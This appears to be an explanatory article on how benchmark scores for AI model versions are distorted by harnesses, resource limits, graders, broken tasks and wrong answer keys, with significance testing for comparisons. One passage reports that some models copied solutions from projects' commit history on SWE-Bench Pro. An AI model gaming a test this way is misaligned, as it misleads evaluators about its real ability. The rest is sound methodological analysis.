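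Reported harness effects vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a smaller version of the test with one harness and 34% with another. A harness that uses more resources isn't necessarily better. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) quotes scores of 57.8% and 52.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

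Most comparisons of harnesses run each combination of model and harness only once or twice, so they cannot separate the harness's effect from ordinary variation between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* separates them by also rerunning unchanged set-ups. It tests seven models with three widely used harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did a change of harness. A change of model changed the result on 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was detectably better than another.

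The larger gaps elsewhere may come partly from how well evaluators connected the harness to the test. The paper cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

A small average effect can hide large effects on particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. A limit on the length of a single response probably caused the Qwen gap. When Qwen reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, a new version that reasons at greater length than its predecessor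 could lose points for reasons unrelated to code quality.

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues contain a more extreme example. These are averages over ten runs at each model's recommended temperature:

| Model | nano-agent harness | R2E-Gym harness |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Gap | 32.1 points | 0.5 points |

Devstral-2 is far ahead of DeepSWE-preview with one harness, but the two models are practically equal with the other, R2E-Gym. Noise between runs cannot explain such a large change in the gap. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it with R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there, but most of the change comes from Devstral-2 doing much worse with that harness.

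*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with three harnesses on 642 repaired coding tasks. It attributed 32% of the variance in results to differences between tasks, 2.7% to models and 0.3% to harnesses. Most of the remaining variance was unexplained variation in single attempts.

But 0.3% of the variance can still correspond to a meaningful difference in scores. If two versions score 96.5% and 93.5%, the 3-point gap accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance in their results. The average again hides a larger difference for one model, Inkling, which scored 84.1% with one harness and 91.6% with another.

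An evaluator can test both versions with one harness, which is better for comparing the models, or with the harness each developer recommends, which is better for comparing the products that people will use. On the 53 tasks of *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 tied at 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent. With their own developers' harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% and Opus 5 scored 69.8%. That gap is two tasks and may be noise.

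### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an investigation that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment. The benchmark specifies an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and stopped a task the moment it used more, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

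Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts (1x) to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting. The p-values in the table give the probability of a change in score at least as large as the measured one if resources made no difference.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
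|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limit from 1x to 3x made the test more reliable without clearly making it easier, because most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, the share of attempts that crashed fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of that gain. The rest came from agents solving tasks in ways that need more memory.

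One task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the memory runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in library, which takes much less memory. Under a tight limit, a version that uses economical methods could therefore outscore one that makes good use of heavy tools, and raising the limit alone could reverse their order.

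The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. In Anthropic's test of 227 problems with ten attempts at each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, but its size varied. Anthropic has not tested other companies' models as rigorously.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit. The gap between them should be large enough to absorb brief spikes but small enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Anthropic considers a limit of 3x reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0. But in a small experiment, almost any difference is within noise. Almost 4 of the 6 points came after 3x, so the score had apparently risen by about 2 points by 3x, and the experiment could not show whether that rise was real. An evaluator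 looking for a 2-point gap between versions should use identical limits for both.

Time limits have similar effects and also make the score depend on the speed of the servers. Dan and colleagues gave each attempt 50 minutes and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks but passed 65 of those 78. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score by 10 points.

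Reaching a limit doesn't always matter, though. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, nine of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts with OpenCode on the hardest tasks ran out of time. A rerun with a much longer limit removed every timeout but changed the number of solved tasks by only one.

Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. It has not measured this effect.

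### Graders

A grading program first has to find the answer in the model's text. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the official graders of eight multiple-choice tests with images, using stored answers from five small open models. When a model didn't clearly choose an option, some graders picked the option with the most similar spelling, some picked at random and others marked the answer wrong. Asked whether an industrial part was defective, one model replied "The object is a nail." The grader treated this as "Yes" and marked it correct. On that test, two models' scores differed by 21 and 22 points depending on whether the grader used the similar-spelling rule or marked such answers wrong. The other three models always answered in the required format, and their scores did not change.

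A grader can misread an answer even when the model follows the required format. On the same test, a reasoning model scored 78.4% if the grader took the last option letter in its response and 68.9% if it took the first, because the model discussed the options before choosing one. This choice could decide a comparison between a version that writes out its reasoning and one that doesn't. More runs would not fix this, because the grader would misread the same kind of response every time.

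Many tests use a second language model to judge answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave judges 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each with an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reference answer. They tried ten judge models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, 60 combinations in all. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and fewer than 90% agreed on 47. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure may be too high, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed.

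Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, and switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. A judge that errs on 3.5% of answers raises a score by 3.5 points if it only accepts wrong answers, and lowers it by 3.5 points if it only rejects correct ones. At that error rate, a 56-point change in leniency moves the score by about 4 points. Using a different judge for each model version could therefore produce a gap as large as many of those in launch tables.

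How well judges agree depends on what they grade. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a judge matched exact rules on 99.3% of whole-number mathematics answers. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two judges agreed on 97.6% of answers to a graduate economics exam. Proofs are harder to grade. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), automatic judging disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. It was too lenient on 45 and too strict on 76.

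The greatest danger to a comparison is a judge that treats the two versions differently. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), two judges agreed on 82% of verdicts about whether an answer contained a critical piece of information. One judge was stricter with every model, but the difference was 12 points for one model and 20 for another. Switching judges would therefore change the gap between those two models by 8 points.

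The arithmetic of an imperfect judge is simple. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

measured score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

If both rates are the same for both versions, the judge's errors shrink the gap between their scores but do not reverse it. Suppose instead that versions A and B each solve 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 98% of the correct answers from both. It also accepts 3% of A's wrong answers and 9% of B's, because B justifies its wrong answers more convincingly. A then scores 50.5% and B 53.5%, a lead of 3 points between equally able versions.

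Real judges can be worse than this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small open models on mathematics questions. The true gap between them was 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts gave a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes having people grade a sample of answers, estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from it, and using those estimates to correct the score. Fiedler shows that when the judge's error rates differ between models, correcting both scores with one model's sample can produce a confident result in the wrong direction. The human-graded sample should therefore include answers from each version.

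### Running a version against itself

An *A/A test* compares a version with itself. The evaluator runs the version twice and puts both runs through the whole procedure, including grading, as if the second came from a new version. Any difference must come from noise or from a change in the set-up.

Suppose that two runs of A on 200 tasks give different results on 24 of them. If nothing in the set-up changed, each of those 24 tasks is equally likely to favor either run. A split of 13 to 11, a gap of 1 point, is unremarkable. But a split of 20 to 4, a gap of 8 points, is suspicious, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 650 tests. The evaluator should then look for a cause, such as a provider's outage, before comparing A with anything else.

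*What Does a Harness Buy?* found a difference between harnesses that appeared in only one of two runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. With only the second run, the researchers would have reported a harness effect.

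An A/A test has to include the same changes in conditions as the real comparison. Running A twice in one afternoon is a poor way to estimate the noise between a run of A in March and a run of B in June. The test also cannot reveal a constant bias. If the harness cuts off long answers, it does so in both runs of A, and the evaluator sees no difference.

The other precautions aim to keep the set-up from differing between versions:

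- **Fix or record every setting.** This includes the provider, number format, temperature, reasoning effort, response limit, prompt, memory, time limit and grader. It also includes the exact release of the harness, since developers of popular harnesses publish more than two releases a day.
- **Interleave the versions.** If A runs one week and B the next, any change in the servers between the two weeks becomes part of the gap, even with ten runs of each. Alternating A and B on the same machines and days exposes both to similar conditions, so most of the effect cancels in the difference.
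- **Keep the outputs and grade them together.** The evaluator can then apply a second rule or judge to the same answers without running the models again. Hiding which version wrote each answer prevents a human grader from favoring one.

The table assumes that the evaluator repeats runs of each version in an unchanged set-up.

| Source of variation | Do more runs remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
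| Rounding and normal changes in server load | Yes | Software that gives identical results at every batch size |
| An outage or slow servers while one version runs | No, unless the runs cover many different days | Interleaving |
| A provider that cuts off answers or ignores a setting | No | A check against the developer's own service |
| A prompt or harness that suits one version | No | Repeating the comparison with others |
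| Memory or time limits that suit one version | No | Testing at a second level |
| A judge that changes its verdict on the same answer | Yes | Grading each answer several times |
| A judge that is more lenient to one version | No | Human grading of a sample from each version |

Deliberately varying a setting can turn some of its bias into noise. If an evaluator tests both versions with five reasonable prompts, an advantage that one prompt gives to A may offset an advantage that another gives to B. The result is also a better guide to how the versions will perform with a user's own prompt.

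Finally, infrastructure failures should be counted separately. Suppose versions A and B each attempt 100 tasks. B solves 50, while A solves 47 and loses six to crashed machines. If the crashes count as failures, A scores 47% and B leads by 3 points. If they are excluded, A scores 47 out of 94, or 50%, and the versions tie. The right rule depends on the cause of the crashes. Random network faults are unrelated to A's ability, so excluding them is fair. But Anthropic found that most attempts that crashed at the tightest memory setting would have failed anyway, and excluding crashes like those would inflate A's score.

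Running the lost tasks again is better, but the rule for repeating them can also introduce bias. In their comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues repeated any attempt that infrastructure had stopped, and any that ran out of time, unless it had already passed. They applied this rule to every combination, but it still gave slower ones more second chances. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding before the first run which errors count as infrastructure failures, repeating only the attempts with those errors, and reporting how many each version had.

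## Wrong answer keys and broken tasks

Even if an evaluator runs two versions under identical conditions, some of their right answers may be marked wrong because the task is faulty. The answer key may be mistaken, the question may have several defensible answers, or the automatic checks may reject working code. Checks can also be so weak that they accept code that doesn't work. These faults are common on the hardest tests. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

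### Why hard tests collect errors

Few people can correct a wrong answer key for a research-level question, whereas a wrong key on a school exam rarely lasts because good students complain. HLE's reviewers all had graduate degrees, but Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety did not require them to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

The way organisers choose questions adds to the problem. HLE's filter kept only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong key passes it almost automatically, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

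Nobody measured how many of HLE's 70,000 submissions had wrong answer keys, but suppose 5% did, or 3,500. If nearly all of those survived filtering, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that remained. The other 9,500 would come from 66,500 sound questions, a survival rate of 14%, so a question with a wrong key would be about seven times as likely to survive as a sound one. If only 2% of submissions had wrong keys, they would make up 11% of the remaining questions.

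A stricter filter raises the share of wrong keys. If the screening models had been good enough to let through only 5% of the sound questions, just over half of the remaining questions would have had wrong keys. Human review and a later bug bounty removed some of HLE's errors, but filtering had already concentrated errors in the pool they started from.

The filter also encouraged trick questions, because contributors competing for $500,000 in prizes could qualify only with questions the models got wrong. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer in the key is oganesson. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is noble.

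Coding benchmarks have a different source of error. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. Developers wrote the accompanying tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. These tests may require a detail that the task description doesn't mention, in which case a good solution fails.

### What the audits found

Human review had missed most of FrontierMath's errors. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. When Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random sample a second time, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch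 AI released version 2 on June 12, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% in all.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings on version 2 are similar to those on the old version, but scores are higher across the board. This makes old and new scores hard to compare. On Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro before the correction and 87% for Claude Fable 5 after it. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 87% of the sound problems. The correction would then explain the whole difference. The same calculation for Tier 4 raises GPT-5.4 Pro from 38% to 61%, still far below Fable 5's 88%. But models could probably pass some of the faulty problems, so the correction probably explains only part of the difference on Tiers 1–3.

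The correction also casts doubt on older conclusions about what models cannot do. GPT-5 failed all 100 extra attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems, which suggested that it could not solve them. With errors in 42% of the test's problems, about four of ten random problems would be faulty, and probably more among those that a model never solves.

Several audits of HLE have produced different results. FutureHouse used a research agent and independent experts to compare the answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with the scientific literature. It found that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that the literature supported about half, and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. HLE's organisers then ran their own expert review and reported lower rates of disagreement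 with the key: 18% for biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% overall.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution, and several models attempted the question. Internal experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the internal experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 corrected questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

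Many of the 1,143 had errors only in the reference solution, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 668 questions had correct answers. After the repairs, accuracy on the text-only questions rose by 7 to 10 points for six of the seven models with full results. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose by 30 to 40 points. For most models, the first rise is about 26% of the second, which implies that about 26% of the questions had a repair that could affect the score.

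Once repaired, these questions were easier than the others. GPT-5.2 solved 52% of them and, by implication, about 40% of the rest of the test. For Grok 4.1, the figures are 43% and about 24%. The filter would produce this pattern, because an easy question could survive it only if its key was wrong. There are two other possible reasons. The rest of the test includes the uncertain questions, some of which may still have wrong keys, and models helped propose the repairs, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

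The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a copy of the test that it has been correcting for a year with internal checks and outside experts. Scale Labs describes the September 2026 release of HLE-Rolling as a path for researchers once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The release replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Repairs tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so researchers can't calculate a model's HLE-Rolling score from its HLE score and have to run the model again.

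For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the grading tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its software project, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review of the flagged tasks by five software engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the test.

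### Why audits of the same test disagree

| Test | Auditor | Tasks examined | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 problems | 42% |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions | 29% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety | A subset | 18% |
| HLE, text-only questions | Zhai and colleagues | All, with many left uncertain | About 26% repaired |
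| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, agents | 286 flagged tasks of 731 | 27.4% of the test |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 | 34.1% of the test |

Part of the disagreement over HLE comes from how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. If one is enough, the organisers' estimate rises from 18% to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. The rule matters because experts also make mistakes. Suppose three independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound questions. At least one of them will object to 27% of those questions, but a majority will object to only 3%.

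Auditors also have to decide how to count answers that experts can't confirm or reject. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at once, the experts judged 37% of the mathematics answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left about two thirds to three quarters of the answers uncertain. An auditor who counts uncertain answers as errors will report a much higher error rate than one who doesn't.

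Some repairs are debatable. One HLE question concerns speculative decoding, a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asks how often the second model accepts a token if both models are the same. The original answer was "less than always", because small rounding differences can make the two disagree. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct in theory. But the original answer is defensible if one reads the question as being about actual hardware, where rounding does change model output.

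The choice of tasks to examine can matter even more. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reports an audit of only the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, which found flaws in at least 59.4% of them. That is at least 16% of the whole test, but the audit did not cover the other tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the test was invalid, and noted that a looser criterion would give a figure near the bottom of that range.

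### What broken tasks do to a gap

Let b be the share of broken tasks. Then

measured score = (1 − b) × score on sound tasks + b × pass rate on broken tasks

If 30% of tasks are broken and no version can pass them, a version that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 63% and one that solves 80% scores 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and no version can score above 70%.

The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from noise if the evaluator compares only overall scores. On a test of 200 tasks, scores of 63% and 56% are 1.4 standard errors apart. Without the 60 broken tasks, the scores are 90% and 80%, which are 2.4 standard errors apart, a significant difference. The broken tasks had pushed both scores towards 50%, where the standard error is largest. A paired comparison avoids this problem because it counts only tasks that one version passes and the other fails, but it still has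 only 140 useful tasks.

A ceiling can also hide that a test has saturated. If a model solves 97% of the sound tasks and its successor solves 99%, the measured score rises from 68% to 69%. The successor seems to have 31 points left to gain but has less than one.

In practice, models can often pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it could not have exceeded 70% if the 30% of tasks that are broken were impossible to pass. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, and only about 512 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 75 of the broken tasks, or about a third. The 70% ceiling is a useful warning, but the effect of broken tasks on a comparison depends on which versions pass them and why.

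### When errors favour one version

Suppose versions A and B both solve 80% of the sound tasks, and 30% of all tasks are broken. If A passes 10% of the broken tasks and B passes 30%, A scores 59% and B scores 65%. B's 6-point lead comes entirely from the broken tasks, and repeating the run will not remove it.

Weak tests can produce such a lead. OpenAI's engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. If a test checks only part of the requested feature, a version that stops after an incomplete fix gets the same credit as one that implements the whole feature. This reduces the more thorough version's lead, and can put that version behind if its extra work breaks an unrelated check.

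Some model versions may also find the answer without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit history. A copied solution passes even an unreasonably strict test, because the developers wrote the test for that solution.

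If a test's answer key is public, a version may have memorised it in training. When the key is wrong, that version can get a point for repeating the error, while a version that works out the right answer gets nothing. Matching a wrong key can be evidence of memorisation, particularly when the answer is a long number that no ordinary mistake would produce. It is weaker evidence on a multiple-choice question, where a version can match a wrong key by guessing. Wrong keys on multiple-choice questions favour the weaker version, because it picks wrong options more often.

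A single fault in a test can lower the scores of only one company's models. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the models that had solved it were GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings, all from OpenAI. The test then had 48 private problems, so the error lowered each of these scores by 2.1 percentage points. Other companies' scores were unaffected because none of their models had solved the problem.

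The results of Zhai and colleagues may contain a larger example. On the HLE questions they later repaired, Gemini 3 Pro originally led GPT-5.2 19.0% to 14.4%. After the repair, GPT-5.2 led 52.5% to 48.9%. Gemini's lead on the full text-only test fell from 7.1 to 4.9 points, although repairing unpassable tasks should, by simple arithmetic, widen a gap. The 8-point change on the repaired questions is probably too large to be noise alone, but it is also one of the largest among the 21 pairs of models. Gemini may have matched more of the wrong keys, or coped better with badly worded questions whose keys were right. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

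### Wrong keys and measured overconfidence

Errors in the key also make a model look more overconfident than it is. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. If 30% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong key, only 63% of these answers are marked correct, and the model appears overconfident by 27 points. Answers at 30% confidence are marked correct 21% of the time, a gap of only 9 points. The false overconfidence equals the fraction of wrong keys times the stated confidence, so it is largest for the most confident answers.

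Faulty answer keys can make a better version look worse calibrated. Suppose the new version is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence, while the old one is right 60% of the time and reports 60%. The same faulty keys make the new version look overconfident by 27 points and the old one by 18. A developer who then lowers the new version's confidence to match its measured accuracy will make it underconfident on every question with a correct key.

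Zhai and colleagues measured how much repairs reduce the problem on HLE. They report calibration error on the same 0-to-100 scale as HLE, where lower is better.

| Model | All text-only questions, before and after | Repaired questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 → 46 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 |

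On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell by 35 points while its accuracy rose by 38. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from scoring its answers correctly rather than from a change in its confidence. Across all text-only questions, repairs lowered the seven models' calibration error by 7 to 10 points, leaving it between 32 and 63. The uncertain questions may account for some of the remaining error, but faulty questions are unlikely to explain most of the overconfidence measured on HLE.

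Confidence can also help to find faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues compared each model's confidence on badly worded questions before and after the wording was corrected. Average confidence on these questions rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 11.1 points, but barely changed over the whole test. The models had apparently been slightly less confident when a question was ambiguous or lacked information. A wrong key can't lower a model's confidence in this way, because the model never sees the key. A confident answer that disagrees with the key is the useful sign that the key may be wrong.

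### Auditing a test

Few evaluators can afford to have experts check every task. A cheaper audit starts where errors are most likely:

1. Run several strong versions, preferably from different developers, and list the tasks on which most of them give the same answer and the key gives another. On a coding test, list the tasks on which apparently good solutions fail the same check.
2. Add every task on which the two versions under comparison gave different answers.
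3. Add a random sample of the remaining tasks, including some that every version passed.
4. Have at least two experts judge each task without knowing which answer is the key or which version gave the others. Bring in a third expert if they disagree.
5. Apply the corrections to all versions. If only the key was wrong, regrade the stored answers. If the wording of the task has changed, run every version on it again.

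When strong model versions agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is good evidence that the key is wrong if the question has many possible answers, because independent mistakes would rarely match. It isn't proof, because models learn from similar data and can make the same mistake. Zhai and colleagues used agreement between models only to flag questions for review, and let experts decide whether the key was wrong.

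Stopping after the first step would correct the scores but could leave the gap wrong. Suppose 20 of 200 keys are wrong. Versions A and B both have the right answer on 12 of these tasks, A alone has it on six, and neither has it on two. If the evaluator checks only the 12 tasks where A and B agree with each other but not with the key, both scores rise by 6 points and the gap stays the same. The six tasks that A alone solved still count as failures, which hides 3 points of A's lead. The second step finds these six tasks because the versions gave different answers.

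Checking only the tasks that a version failed biases its score upward. The check can restore points that the version lost to faulty tasks or answer keys, but it can't remove points gained from weak tests or memorised wrong answers. A developer who does this only for a new model can make it appear to improve on the old one when it hasn't.

A partial rerun can introduce a smaller bias of the same type. The January 2026 update to FrontierMath also corrected the wording of a second Tier 4 problem, and Epoch AI reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. This saved money, and weaker models were unlikely to solve the problem, but only the stronger models got a second attempt.

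Experts can use the random sample in the third step to estimate how many errors the audit has missed. Suppose they check 60 suspicious tasks from a test of 500 and find 40 broken. They also check a random 100 of the other 440 and find five broken. At that rate, 22 of the 440 would be broken, which brings the estimated total to 62, or about 12% of the test. Counting only the broken tasks in the suspicious group would have given 8%. Because the sample is small, the estimated total has a standard error of about 8 tasks.

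Some tasks will remain undecided, as 689 did in HLE. The evaluator can calculate the score gap between versions with and without them. If a different version leads when they are removed, the comparison depends on tasks whose right answers nobody has established.

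## Testing whether one version beats another

On FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. An evaluator who has both versions' results on every task can test such a lead by sorting the tasks into four groups: solved by both versions, solved only by the newer one, solved only by the older one, and solved by neither.

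The published totals don't give these groups, but Astra missed only one problem, so there are just two possibilities. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that AI models have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, counting all models and attempts. If Sol was among those that solved the problem Astra missed, the table looks like this:

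| | Sol solved | Sol failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Astra solved** | 33 | 7 |
| **Astra failed** | 1 | 0 |

Only the eight discordant tasks, seven wins for Astra and one loss, are evidence about which model is better.

### McNemar's exact test

*McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, applies the reasoning of an A/A test to two different versions. If they are equally good, each discordant task is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that the coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction. With n discordant tasks, of which the trailing version won c, it is

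p = 2 × ( C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,c) ) / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. If the two versions won equally many, p is simply 1. Eight tosses have 256 possible outcomes. One of them has no losses and eight have exactly one, so a 7–1 split gives p = 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.070. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Astra's lead of 14.6 points is not significant.

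If Sol also failed the problem that Astra missed, the split is 6–0 and p is 2/64, or 0.031, which is significant. The scores are 40 and 34 in both cases, so readers can't tell from the launch table whether Astra significantly beat its predecessor. That depends on whether Sol solved that one problem.

### What 41 problems can show

With one run of each version and no losses, a lead of five problems gives p = 0.0625 and a lead of six gives 0.031. So no lead under six problems, or about 15 points, can pass this test. Every loss raises the requirement:

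| Losses | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Lead in problems | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 24.4 |

Even a clearly better version will usually lose on some problems because of prediction noise. When GPT-5 Pro attempted the older Tier 4 twice, each attempt solved two problems that the other didn't. If a new version loses on two problems, it needs a lead of almost 20 points to show that it is better.

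A version with a perfect score can't have any losses, so the totals are enough to do the test. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 problems when Epoch AI ran it in September 2026. The table compares it with other models, using each model's best configuration, which adds a bias. The scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 95.0% and 90.0%, fit a total of 40 problems rather than 41, so those two comparisons cover 40.

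| Compared with | Solved | Wins and losses of GPT-6.1 Sol | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 1–0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 40 | 2–0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 36 of 40 | 4–0 | 0.125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 41 | 5–0 | 0.0625 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 41 | 7–0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33 of 41 | 8–0 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 32 of 41 | 9–0 | 0.004 |

Even the best possible result on this test is therefore not significantly better than five failures, so no future model can show a significant improvement over Fable 5.1 in a single run.

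Published claims often rest on gaps of about this size. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, a difference of about five problems. The most favourable split for Fable 5, five wins and no losses, would give p = 0.0625. If Fable 5 also failed two problems that GPT-5.5 solved, the split would be 7–2 and p would be 0.18. 量子位 gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, which is 37 problems instead of 36, perhaps from another run or effort setting. The most favourable split would then be 6–0, and the lead could be significant.

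### Which version of the test

The exact test wrongly declares a winner between equal versions less often than the nominal 5% of the time, because discordant tasks come in whole numbers and p can take only certain values. With five discordant tasks, the smallest possible p is 0.0625, so the test never declares a winner. With six, the smallest is 0.031, and the test wrongly declares a winner 3.1% of the time.

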